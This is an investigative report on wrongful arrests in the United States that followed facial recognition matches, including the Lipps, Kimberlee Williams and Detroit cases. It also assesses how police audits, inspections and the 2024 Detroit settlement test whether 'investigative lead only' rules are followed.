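In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card took thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on a fake ID through their own facial recognition software. It returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota. West Fargo police shared the lead with Fargo detectives, who had asked for it.

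In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted that the detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had searched with the surveillance photographs as well as the one on a fake ID. This matters because the ID photograph may not show the person carrying it, so even a perfect match could have identified somebody whose picture the thief had used. Yet according to charging documents described in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, facial recognition had identified Lipps as the suspect in the surveillance videos.

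Fargo apparently had no written rule on facial recognition at the time. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) lists March 25, 2026, as its date of first issue, three months after Lipps left jail. Her lawyers argue that the police still knew not to charge someone on a match alone.

In her complaint, as summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps says that a Fargo detective requested a warrant without a thorough investigation, and that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the footage. Police arrested her in July 2025. She went free on Christmas Eve, after she and her attorney supplied bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. She had spent more than five months in custody, but not all of it was due to the match,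 because her time in a Tennessee jail also covered alleged probation violations in an unrelated case.

The police account has changed more than once. WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation* reports that Zibolski first said his department had made no mistakes. About a week later, on March 24, he acknowledged several errors and apologised for the damage to public trust, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He told KFGO (2026) that he had found no malicious or intentional conduct and suggested "a lack of knowledge" as the cause. The city has since denied all of Lipps's allegations and asked a federal judge to dismiss her $10 million lawsuit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

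Fargo's new policy addresses what went wrong fairly directly. Officers may no longer use another police department's software. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must also review whether independent evidence, such as phone data or bank records, supports the match. A detective who had looked at Lipps's bank records would probably have cleared her before the arrest.

### Maryland: "recognized"

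A facial recognition match can reach a detective without being recognizable as one, as happened in Kimberlee Williams's case. In December 2019 and January 2020, a woman impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. According to Yu and Wessler, Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, became the suspect after a bank investigator sent an image from the security footage to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with her name and photograph.

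The investigator told police in Montgomery County that the name came from "facial recognition software", but didn't say who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that someone had "recognized" the woman as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County investigation. That wording suggests that someone who knew her had identified her. Police may also have taken the mention of Montgomery County as support from another police force, when it was based on the same match.

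The detectives compared the photographs themselves, then obtained warrants without telling the court about the facial recognition search. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland, though her social media posts from the period were location-tagged in Oklahoma. One of the thefts involved a cheque made out to a name with no connection to the accounts, and nobody followed it up. Officers at a military base in Oklahoma discovered the warrants during an identity check in June 2021, and she spent six months in jail.

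Maryland did not pass its facial recognition law until 2024, and Yu and Wessler mention no earlier local rule and give no police account of the arrest. A rule might not have helped in the two counties that received only the word "recognized", because a detective can't follow a rule about matches without knowing there was one. Private searches may make this problem more common. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, writes that a lawsuit over an arrest in Reno, Nevada, raises questions about police reliance on a private security system.

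### Five ways to fail

The wrongful arrests involved five kinds of failure, and most involved more than one. A plain sole-basis rule clearly prohibits only one of the five.

| Failure | Examples | Does a plain sole-basis rule forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| No further inquiry, or only a second look at the photographs | Lipps (as alleged), Kimberlee Williams | Yes, unless the second look counts as corroboration |
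| A lineup used as corroboration | Trevis Williams, Dillon, Richardson | No |
| Contrary evidence ignored or left out | Trevis Williams's height, Dillon's home and denial | No |
| The match hidden behind vague wording | "Recognized" in Kimberlee Williams's case | No, and it makes a breach hard to detect |
| A lead passed to another agency without its warning | Kimberlee Williams, Dillon (as alleged) | No, and the recipient may not know that the rule applies |

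Ignoring contrary evidence is the hardest of these to prevent with a rule about matches. A detective who believes he has found the offender may collect independent evidence, as O'Connell did with the plate readers, and then disregard it when it contradicts the match. A rule that requires police to look for corroboration does not require them to report that they found none. They would need a separate duty to tell the judge about evidence against the match.

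A more practical way to keep warnings from getting lost is to send the original report along with the name. Fargo's detectives would then have known which photograph West Fargo had searched, and the Maryland detectives would have known that software, not an acquaintance, had "recognized" Williams. This works only if the person who ran the search wrote a report, and a stranger on an email list has no obligation to write one.

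### How many cases are known

By November 2026, the public knew of at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches. Yu and Wessler listed 14 that spring, and Richardson's became the fifteenth in June. In the sixteenth case, Kentucky police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports on his lawsuit. Three of the 16 arrests were in Detroit.

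The total has roughly doubled since the Post counted eight in January 2025, partly because older arrests have become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, for example, but her case became public only in April 2026. The increase therefore does not show that wrongful arrests have become more frequent. If such delays are common, more arrests from recent years have yet to become public.

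The list also over-represents people whose cases collapsed. Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Lynch in 2015 over a fifty-dollar drug sale, and he maintained that the software had matched him falsely. The algorithm had given the match a low confidence rating, but he could not obtain enough material before trial to challenge it. He is not among Yu and Wessler's 14. An innocent person who pleaded guilty would be missing for the same reason.

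### The limits of case evidence

In an earlier investigation, published in October 2024, the Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations from departments in 15 states and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that police had used facial recognition, according to Biometric Update. Defendants who don't know about a match have no reason to report a false one. The Post also found that police in Austin and San Francisco got around local bans on facial recognition by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches for them. In New York, Legal Aid lawyers allege that officers have used photographs from outside the approved gallery, which could keep those searches out of the department's figures.

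The number of searches is rarely known either. The Florida database used in Dillon's case is an exception, with more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 96,000 a year, but that number is not enough to calculate an error rate. If 2 percent of those searches led to an arrest and 1 percent of the arrests were wrong, this one system would lead to about 19 wrongful arrests a year, more than the known total for the whole country since 2019. If only one arrest in a thousand were wrong, there would be about two a year. The known cases can't show which figure is closer, because nobody publishes how many arrests follow a match or checks how many were mistaken.

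Hindsight may also make the failures look more obvious than they were. An arrest is on the list only because evidence later cleared the person, so nearly every case will include a fact that police could have found earlier. This does not excuse the detectives who already had such facts and left them out. But it does mean that we can't use the list to estimate how often police skip these checks in ordinary cases, including those where the match was right.

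Cases where the rule worked are even harder to see. When a detective checks an alibi and drops a suspect, there is no arrest, no lawsuit and usually no news report. West Fargo's police may be a rare visible example. They had the same match to Lipps and were investigating a similar fraud, but they charged nobody because, they said, their detectives "did not have enough evidence to charge any person of interest". The public knows about that decision only because police in the next city charged Lipps.

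## What have audits and inspections found about compliance?

An auditor can avoid the gaps in a list of wrongful arrests by picking cases from police records without knowing how they ended. Official bodies in the United States and Britain have reviewed police use of facial recognition several times since 2021, but few picked cases this way, and most did not look at arrests.

Most of these reviews were process audits, which check whether required steps such as training and sign-offs took place. A case audit examines the files of individual investigations to check what evidence supported the police action. A force whose detectives arrest people on a match and a lineup could easily pass a process audit, because all the signatures might be in place, while a force that has arrested nobody improperly could fail. An "investigative lead only" rule governs what detectives do after they receive a match,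 so only a case audit can test whether they obey it.

### New York: the missing sign-off

On November 17, 2026, New York City's Department of Investigation, which oversees city agencies, published a review of the NYPD's facial recognition policy. The Legal Aid Society, a public defender organization, had requested one 15 months earlier in a letter to the department's inspector general for the NYPD, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025). The NYPD's main unit for these searches is the Facial Identification Section. The Legal Aid Society alleged that a smaller unit in the Intelligence Division, which it called "covert," had produced matches from outside the approved gallery, in some cases after the main section had found none.

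If that is true, it weakens one of the better safeguards, the examiners' ability to reject every candidate, which protects whichever lookalike the software ranked first. A detective who can then take the same probe image to another unit with more photographs gets a second chance at a match, and the larger gallery may contain even closer lookalikes.

Press coverage of the review focused on reports that the NYPD ran about 26,000 searches in 2025 and that about a third of searches went ahead without a supervisor's review. Published accounts disagree about which searches that third refers to, and two from CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, conflict. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) attributes the 26,000 analyses to the Facial Identification Section and the unreviewed third to the Intelligence Division. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), published five days earlier,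 attributes all 26,000 to the Intelligence Division.

The 26,000 searches seem more likely to belong to the Facial Identification Section, since the NYPD's examiners already had 9,850 requests in 2019. In that case, the widely repeated figure of 8,700 unreviewed searches is wrong, because it is a third of 26,000 and not a third of the Intelligence Division's own searches. The number unreviewed could be much smaller. If the division ran 1,500 searches, for example, about 500 went unreviewed.

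The two accounts do agree that the missing check was the supervisor's review, which happens before a lead goes to detectives. Its absence does not mean that police arrested anyone without independent evidence. It does not even mean that a third of the division's leads went out unapproved, because some of the searches may have produced no lead to approve.

How much the missing supervisor check matters depends on what the supervisor would have done. In the earlier worked example, a supervisor who compared the faces again and accepted 90 percent of the true matches and 80 percent of the lookalikes would raise the share of correct leads only from about 79 to 81 percent. A supervisor who also asked where the probe image came from could raise it further, because the review found that some probe images did not show the suspect.

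### Searching with somebody else's face

Investigators had used publicly available photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects, which NYPD policy forbids. A detective might do this when footage of a robbery is too poor to search but the robber reminds someone of an actor. The software then finds people who look like the actor. Whether they also look like the robber depends on one person's impression that the actor does.

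In 2019 Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology obtained records showing that NYPD officers had run a facial recognition search with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, because a witness had described a suspect who looked like him. According to techyes' *The NYPD uses altered images in its facial recognition system*, the search produced a match, and police later arrested the man it matched for a petty offence. Georgetown also found that officers had altered probe images before searching.

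Georgetown's researchers followed a search through to an arrest, as a case audit would, but they relied on the records they could get, so their examples show that stand-ins were used, but not how often. The 2026 finding suggests that a written ban did not end the practice. An examiner can catch a stand-in fairly easily by asking for the original footage, so this is one of the simpler breaches to prevent.

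The review also found nearly 100 approved requests to search photographs held by Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency. That is few compared with 26,000, but these searches cover people who have never been arrested and would not appear in New York's own gallery.

### What "largely complies" means

The Department of Investigation also found that the NYPD largely complies with the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act. This 2020 law requires the NYPD to publish policies on how it uses surveillance technology, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The NYPD can comply by describing its rules accurately, even if its detectives don't follow them.

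The inspector general had reached much the same conclusion four years earlier. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022) announced the first review under the Act. Investigators interviewed officials and read policy documents. According to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*, they judged that the facial recognition policy "largely complies" but gives minimal information about how the NYPD uses the technology. The 2026 review also found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping.

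At a city council hearing in February 2025, NYPD Deputy Commissioner Gerber acknowledged that officers had not always followed department policies, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025). Council member Tiffany Cabán complained at the same hearing that the statistics on the NYPD's facial recognition page dated from 2019. The page therefore gave outsiders no recent official count of searches, possible matches or arrests.

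The New York City Department of Investigation (DOI) made 17 recommendations, and the NYPD says it is reviewing the report. *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) reported in April that the NYPD had fully implemented about 58 percent of the inspector general's past recommendations and rejected about 17 percent.

Agencies do not always carry out even the recommendations they accept. In 2023, the inspector general's office, OIG-NYPD, recommended that supervisors review decisions to keep people in the city's gang database or remove them from it. The NYPD accepted the recommendation, but a follow-up found that supervisors were still not reviewing those decisions. The gang database is unrelated to face matching, but the missing safeguard was again a supervisor's review.

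The 2026 report includes a letter from Legal Aid describing the arrest of Trevis Williams. Legal Aid says it has seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years. At most six of the 16 publicly known cases happened in New York, so unless Legal Aid counts differently, at least one of its seven cases is not publicly known. An auditor with access to police files could have looked for more such cases.

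### England and Wales: intelligence or evidence?

The British police version of the "investigative lead only" rule is that a match from retrospective facial recognition (RFR) is intelligence, which may guide an investigation, and not evidence. In November 2026, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence".

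The government had asked for this inspection after the National Physical Laboratory found bias in the algorithm that police used to search the national database. On its web page, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the government said it was confident that "established training, processes and operational practices protect the public" from that bias. The argument was that a biased candidate list does little harm if trained people check every result and investigators corroborate it. The inspectors were therefore examining the safeguard the government relied on.

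UK police inspectors found weaknesses in how police ran retrospective facial recognition searches and acted on the results. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, some users submitted blurred probe images or images with several faces. Some investigators "didn't always carry out enough corroborative enquiries before acting on potential matches". In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so poor checking would harm these groups most.

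This review comes closest of the official reviews to testing the rule, because the inspectors considered what investigators did after receiving a match. It is also the clearest official evidence that some officers had never learned the rule. Training could fix that more easily than it could change the behavior of a detective who knows the rule and is convinced the match is right.

The findings do not give a rate, however, and "some investigators" could mean a handful or a third of them. At the 2024 rate of about 250,000 searches a year, over-reliance in even one search in a thousand would mean about 250 cases a year.

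In response to the inspection, Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said the police remained committed to responsible use and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called the findings alarming and said police were not logging their searches. Pete Fussey, a professor at the University of Southampton who has advised the police, responded by pointing to examples of investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value, although the law requires meaningful human scrutiny.

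In 2025 the inspectorate had called for more facial recognition searches, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported. That is consistent with its criticism of the checking, since forces can use the technology too little and also check its results badly. But if forces search more often before they improve the checking, bad arrests will probably increase along with good ones. The inspectors also want a clearer legal framework, and the government is planning a law.

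### Why the data protection audits look better

Early findings from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, were much more favourable. The ICO (2025) reported a "high level of assurance" that South Wales Police and Gwent Police complied with that law. It noted that trained staff oversaw the technology and that no decisions were solely automated. It also said the audit was a snapshot of two forces and did not amount to approval for others.

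The audit's method helps to explain the result. According to the ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025), the auditors assessed whether the forces' use of facial recognition was necessary, proportionate, fair and accurate, and whether the whole process complied with data protection law. Their standard method starts with a review of documents. That is a reasonable way to audit data protection, but it would not reveal whether a particular detective had any evidence besides a match when he arrested someone.

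If an officer looks at a match, agrees with it and arrests the person, a human has made the decision. The arrest could therefore satisfy the requirement that no decision be solely automated, even if the only evidence was a resemblance. So the ICO's high assurance does not contradict the inspectorate's finding that some investigators failed to corroborate matches.

Computer Weekly reported that South Wales Police said its use of facial recognition had never led to a wrongful arrest and had produced no false alerts for several years. The force has used the technology for longer than most and may well be better at it. But alerts come from live facial recognition, where mistakes tend to be noticed immediately, whereas a mistaken arrest after a retrospective search can take months to be discovered. Computer Weekly also noted that the published summary gave the priority of each recommendation but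 no specifics, so readers could not tell what the auditors wanted the forces to fix.

Later audits were less favourable. Leicestershire Police, which began trying out retrospective searches in 2015, received only "reasonable" assurance, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live deployments before its audit because the force had itself identified possible accuracy and bias problems.

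In August 2026 the ICO summarised its audits of five forces, including London's Metropolitan Police. It had made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* quotes the ICO's finding that "compliance remains inconsistent overall". Forces needed clearer senior oversight, better training and better records of where images came from and who received them. Some staff also needed to understand their roles better, which fits what the inspectorate found three months later.

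Compliance was higher for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. One likely reason is that live deployments are planned public operations. In South Wales and Gwent, officers had to apply formally for each deployment and show that it was necessary. A retrospective search happens at a desk as part of an ordinary investigation, and nobody outside the case has to know about it.

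Auditors also depend on what the police disclose. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney said the ICO had learned of the bias in the national database's algorithm only the previous week. She called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. This was about three months after the favourable report on South Wales and Gwent.

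### US federal agencies: nothing to sample

Federal investigators often searched systems owned by states or private companies. In 2021, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 13 of the 14 agencies that used such systems in criminal investigations did not know which ones their employees were using. One agency said its employees used none, then polled them and discovered more than 1,000 searches. Without a list of searches, an agency cannot select cases to audit.

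Two years later, GAO reviewed training at seven law enforcement agencies that used outside facial recognition services. All seven had begun using the services without requiring any training, and they ran about 60,000 searches without such a requirement. By April 2023, only two had introduced one. The agencies therefore had little basis for assuming that staff knew how to interpret a result, though the findings do not show that the searches led to bad arrests.

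Progress since then has been slow. In December 2023 the Justice Department issued an interim policy that requires its agencies to track their use of facial recognition systems, but it later put the final version on hold. One of those agencies, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, told GAO it had not drafted its own policy and would consider one when the department gave it direction. In March 2026, nearly five years after recommending that the bureau track these systems, GAO still considered the recommendation only partially addressed.

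The US Commission on Civil Rights reached a similar view of the federal government as a whole. Its chair, Rochelle Garza, called the absence of standard rules "alarming", according to FedScoop's *Civil rights commission finds 'concerning lack of federal oversight' of facial recognition*. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security plans to give local police the facial recognition technology that immigration agents use. A city's auditors may find searches made with it hard to trace if the records stay with the federal government.

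### What each review measured

The table includes the Washington Post's investigation for comparison, because the reporters examined arrest records directly.

| Review | What it examined | Main finding | Did it examine the evidence behind arrests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Department of Investigation, 2022 | Published policies, interviews | Policy largely complies with the disclosure law | No |
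| New York Department of Investigation, 2026 | Policy, training, oversight, records | Supervisor review missing from about a third of one division's searches | Not in its reported findings |
| HMICFRS, 2026 | Retrospective searches and how investigators used them | Some investigators did not know the rule or did too little to corroborate | Apparently in some cases, but without a rate |
| Information Commissioner, 2025–26 | Data protection at five forces | Inconsistent compliance, 107 recommendations | No |
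| GAO, 2021 | Tracking of outside systems | 13 of 14 agencies did not know what employees used | No |
| GAO, 2023 | Training and policy at seven agencies | All seven began without required training | No |
| Washington Post, 2025 | Arrest records from 23 US police departments | 15 departments had arrested people without independent evidence | Yes, but it counted departments, not arrests |

Process audits are still useful. A missing log or an untrained examiner is a problem in itself, and an auditor can find it quickly without judging anyone's evidence. Good records also make case audits possible. But none of these reviews can show what share of arrests made after a match were supported by independent evidence, a figure that would settle much of the argument between the police and their critics.

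### What a sound case audit would sample

New York already has an example of the right kind of audit in its oversight of stop-and-frisk. Mylan Denerstein, the court-appointed monitor of the NYPD's stops, examined a sample of 603 for a report on specialized units. She found that these units made unconstitutional stops at a higher rate than the rest of the department (Lane, 2026, *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds*). She checked whether the stops were constitutional, not just whether officers had filled in the forms. An auditor could review arrests that follow a face match in the same way, and Detroit's settlement did require an audit of past warrants.

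The auditor should draw the sample from the software's search logs rather than from police reports, because vague wording in a report may hide the match, as happened in Maryland. The auditor can then follow each lead to what came next, including an arrest, a lineup or a decision to drop the suspect.

For each arrest, the auditor would write down what police knew at the time, set aside the match, any lineup and any officer's comparison of the photographs, and then judge whether the remaining evidence connects the person to the crime. The auditor should also record any evidence that pointed the other way and whether the judge heard about it. Ideally, the auditor would not know the outcome of the case, to guard against hindsight.

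An audit of this kind should measure how often arrests lack independent evidence rather than count wrongful arrests, which may be too rare for a sample to catch. If 1 percent of arrests after a match are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them (0.99 to the power of 100). A sample would need about 300 arrests to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and the auditor might not recognise it from the file. A lack of independent evidence is probably much more common and is easier to see. If 20 percent of arrests lack it, the estimate would usually fall between 12 and 28 percent with a sample of 100, and between 16 and 24 percent with a sample of 400.

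Auditors need to sample small units separately. Suppose a department made 1,000 arrests after matches, 900 from its main facial recognition unit and 100 from an intelligence unit. A random sample of 100 would include only about ten from the intelligence unit, too few to estimate its rate of noncompliance reliably. The auditor could instead take 50 from each. If 5 of the main unit's 50 arrests and 20 of the intelligence unit's 50 lacked independent evidence, the rates would be 10 and 40 percent. Weighting those rates by each unit's share of arrests would give 13 percent for the whole department. Pooling the 100 files without weighting them would give 25 percent, almost twice as high.

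Incomplete files, like those the Post received from 17 departments, are harder to assess. Leaving them out could make a department look more compliant than it is, since a detective who gathered no evidence has little to write down. An honest auditor would therefore report a range. If 60 of 100 files are complete and 12 of those lack independent evidence, the share of all 100 cases lacking it is between 12 percent, if all 40 incomplete cases had such evidence, and 52 percent, if none did. A range that wide would not settle whether detectives follow the rule, but it would give the department a good reason to require them to record their evidence before making an arrest.

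## Did the Detroit settlement change what police do?

Detroit's police ran 102 facial recognition searches in 2023 and nine in 2025. In June 2024, the city settled Robert Williams's lawsuit by agreeing to some of the strictest rules in the country, which a federal court can enforce until June 2028. But searches began to fall about a year before the settlement, and search counts don't measure what detectives do once they have a match.

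The department bought its software in 2017 and used it for about two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet. In April 2019 its Crime Intelligence Unit, whose analysts handle the searches, adopted a procedure that called for a second examiner and a printed warning on every result. Detectives outside the unit did not have to follow it. The first department-wide directive came in September 2019 and remained in force until the department tightened its rules in August 2023.

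### The arrest of Robert Williams

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) sets out Williams's side of the case. Detroit officials had already conceded several of its main points at a public meeting in July 2020.

On October 2, 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The security cameras never caught his face clearly. A salesperson had talked to him for about 25 seconds in good light, but detectives took no statements from anyone who had been in the store.

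Five months later, a detective sent a still from the footage to the Crime Intelligence Unit, which passed it to the Michigan State Police. Their report named Williams based on an expired driver's licence photo. The state also had a newer photo of him, but it had not come up as a likely match. The report included a statement that it was not probable cause to arrest, and the words "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY" highlighted in red.

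Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court, and the one employee he lined up to view photographs never did so. On July 30 he turned to a loss-prevention contractor for the company. She had never seen the thief in person, only the same video that the police had, and another detective had already told her about the facial recognition match. She compared six photographs with a still from the video while Bussa stood a few feet away, and she picked Williams, which added little more than another opinion about the same poor image.

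Bussa wrote his warrant request the same day. He reported a facial recognition "hit" and the contractor's choice, but did not mention that she had seen only the video. He also left out that he suspected the thief of robbing other shops, and that police had a licence plate for that thief which had no link to Williams. No supervisor from Bussa's chain of command was in the office, so a sergeant from the timekeeping section, who had no investigative experience, approved the request. Prosecutors and a magistrate authorised the warrant in August without seeing the video.

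Police arrested Williams outside his home on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face, and they realised he was not the man in it. They said they had no authority to release him, and he spent about eight more hours in custody. At the time of the theft, he had been driving home from work outside Detroit. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

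James Craig, then the police chief, called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said he was convinced that the September 2019 directive would have prevented the arrest. It would have prevented the search, because shoplifting was not an eligible crime. But the directive did not require anyone to review warrants from earlier searches, and police arrested Williams almost four months after it took effect.

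### Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff

Bussa was also investigating an assault and theft that the victim had recorded on a phone. The search for that case returned Michael Oliver, in a report that carried the warning required by the April 2019 procedure. The detective who ran the lineup knew which photograph showed the suspect, and the person viewing it picked Oliver. According to the complaint, Bussa's warrant request did not mention that Oliver's arms are covered in tattoos, while the man in the video had none. Police arrested Oliver on July 31, 2019, and held him for three days. In both cases, a detective received the warning, but no specific rule barred going straight to a lineup.

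Porcha Woodruff's arrest in February 2023 is a better test of the September 2019 directive, which had by then been in force for more than three years. Police arrested her for robbery and carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that Chief James White later said the software had done what it was designed to do and the problem lay with the lineup and the lead detective. The detective knew that the witnesses had not described a pregnant carjacker, but did not go back and ask them about it.

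The police may well have followed all the directive's rules on searching. Carjacking was an eligible crime, and the directive did not forbid a lineup straight after a match. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2023) for late June lists no searches that violated policy that year. That could be correct despite Woodruff's arrest, since the figure covers only searches, not what investigators did afterwards.

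The Detroit Police Department adopted several protections before the settlement. After Woodruff sued in August 2023, it banned the use of facial recognition photographs in lineups and required two commanding officers to approve any arrest or warrant request that followed a match. S.T.O.P. (2023) warned that these changes would not adequately protect innocent people. By March 2024 the department had also adopted double-blind lineups, in which the officer showing the photographs does not know which one is the suspect's.

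### What the settlement requires

On June 28, 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan entered an order that addresses the sequence that led to all three arrests. It requires police to have independent evidence before a photo lineup, and "additional independent reliable evidence" beyond the match and the lineup before they make an arrest or request a warrant.

Only someone who saw the offender in person may view a lineup, a rule that would have excluded the Shinola contractor. Officers may not tell witnesses that police used facial recognition. Witnesses must record how confident they are, and police must record the procedure on video where possible.

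The lineup could still be unfair to a lookalike, because officers must avoid fillers who closely resemble the suspect, including other faces from a search. The requirement for evidence before the lineup is therefore especially important.

The settlement also specifies what police must include in their paperwork. The examiner must show the original, unedited probe image and list anything that makes it unreliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. The paperwork must also include the date of the matched photograph and the number of other photographs of that person in the database. In Williams's case, these entries would have shown that the match was to an old photograph and that a newer one existed. Police must attach the lead report to any warrant request and give it to prosecutors whenever facial recognition was used at any stage of an investigation that leads to charges.

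On the last page of the form, investigators tick the further evidence they have found, such as DNA, fingerprints, phone records or witness statements, and the two commanding officers approve or deny the arrest. "Witness statements" is the loosest category, because the form includes no standard for what a statement must establish.

New detectives must study the rules, all sworn officers must train on them every year, and existing precinct detectives had to be trained within a year. These requirements respond to one of the complaint's main allegations, that Bussa had received no training as a detective and that officers could confirm they had read a new policy by ticking a box. The city paid $300,000 without admitting liability, according to BridgeDetroit's *How to find Detroit police crime data*.

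### An audit without published results

The settlement also required an audit of past cases. The department's Civil Rights Division had 180 days to go through its log of facial recognition requests, which begins on February 22, 2017, and find every lead followed by an arrest or a warrant up to August 10, 2023. For each case, the auditors had to record whether police had used a lineup and what independent evidence supported the arrest or warrant. If there was no independent evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor.

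This case audit covers every case instead of a sample, and the official reviews in New York and Britain mostly did not include audits of this kind. Its main weakness is that the department audits itself.

The deadline passed in late December 2024. In April 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the department had completed the audit but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. The ACLU's web page on the case, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, links to depositions and expert reports but not audit results, and no findings appear to be public. The agreement does not require the police to publish the findings or share them with Williams's lawyers. This is a serious omission because outsiders cannot check whether the auditors accepted weak evidence as independent.

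The results could be very informative. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Detroit ran an average of about 125 searches a year, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Detroit Police Department faces lawsuits over its use of facial recognition technology*. That implies about 800 searches in the audit period. If half of them produced leads and a quarter of those leads were followed by arrests, the audit would cover about 100 arrests. But it would describe only what police did before the stricter rules, so measuring a change would also require an audit of the arrests made since.

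### Searches before and after

The department reports its searches every week to the Board of Police Commissioners, its civilian oversight body. The annual totals for 2023 and 2024 come from a presentation to the board, the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025). The weekly reports make it possible to divide those years into shorter periods. They include the June 2023 report and the department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2024) for late February. The 2020 figures come from BridgeDetroit.

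| Period | Searches | Searches per month | Possible matches or leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 10 | about 69 |
| January 1 to June 25, 2023 | 69 | 12 | 30 |
| Rest of 2023 | 33 | 5 | 10 |
| January 1 to February 25, 2024 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Rest of 2024 | 21 | 2 | 13 |
| January 1 to December 21, 2025 | 9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| January 1 to April 12, 2026 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

The last two rows come from the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* for late December (2025) and mid-April (2026). The department later told BridgeDetroit that it had run 28 searches in 2024, one more than it had told the board. It changed its wording during 2025 from "possible match" to "investigative lead developed", so the last column may not be strictly comparable across years.

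The search rate had already fallen from about 12 a month to about three by February 2024, four months before the settlement. It then fell by roughly another three-quarters, to less than one a month in 2025. The settlement may explain some of the second fall, but it cannot explain the first unless the police were already acting on terms they expected to accept.

### Why the searches fell

The department credits the stricter rules for the drop in searches. This is plausible if those rules include the August 2023 changes, since searches roughly halved in the second half of that year. The rules also make a match less useful to a detective. Before August 2023, a match could lead straight to a lineup and then to a warrant. Now the detective has to find other evidence before the lineup and persuade two commanding officers before the arrest. With only a blurry image and one witness, a search may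 no longer be worth requesting.

Detectives may also be avoiding searches that the rules allow and that would help. They can be fired for a violation, and each of the three arrests led to a lawsuit and bad publicity. This caution would produce the same fall in searches, but it would also leave unsolved some crimes that police could have solved. We can't use the timing to distinguish the two explanations, because Woodruff's lawsuit and the new rules came in the same month.

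The search results are weak evidence about which searches detectives gave up. If they had dropped only the hopeless ones, a larger share of the rest should have produced leads. That share rose from 39 percent in 2023 to 56 percent in 2024, but in 2025 only one of nine searches produced a lead. If the true rate were 40 percent, nine searches would produce one lead or none about 7 percent of the time, so the 2025 result could be chance. It could also mean that examiners have become more careful, or that detectives now search only when everything else has failed. Victoria Camille, a member of the board, told BridgeDetroit that the technology should be reserved for "the last resort".

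The limits on eligible crimes explain little of the fall, because they date from September 2019 and police still ran 102 searches in 2023. Police may not have applied them strictly at first. Eight of the 115 searches in 2020 were for offences other than assault, robbery or murder, and some of these, such as arson and damage to property, appear to fall outside the permitted list.

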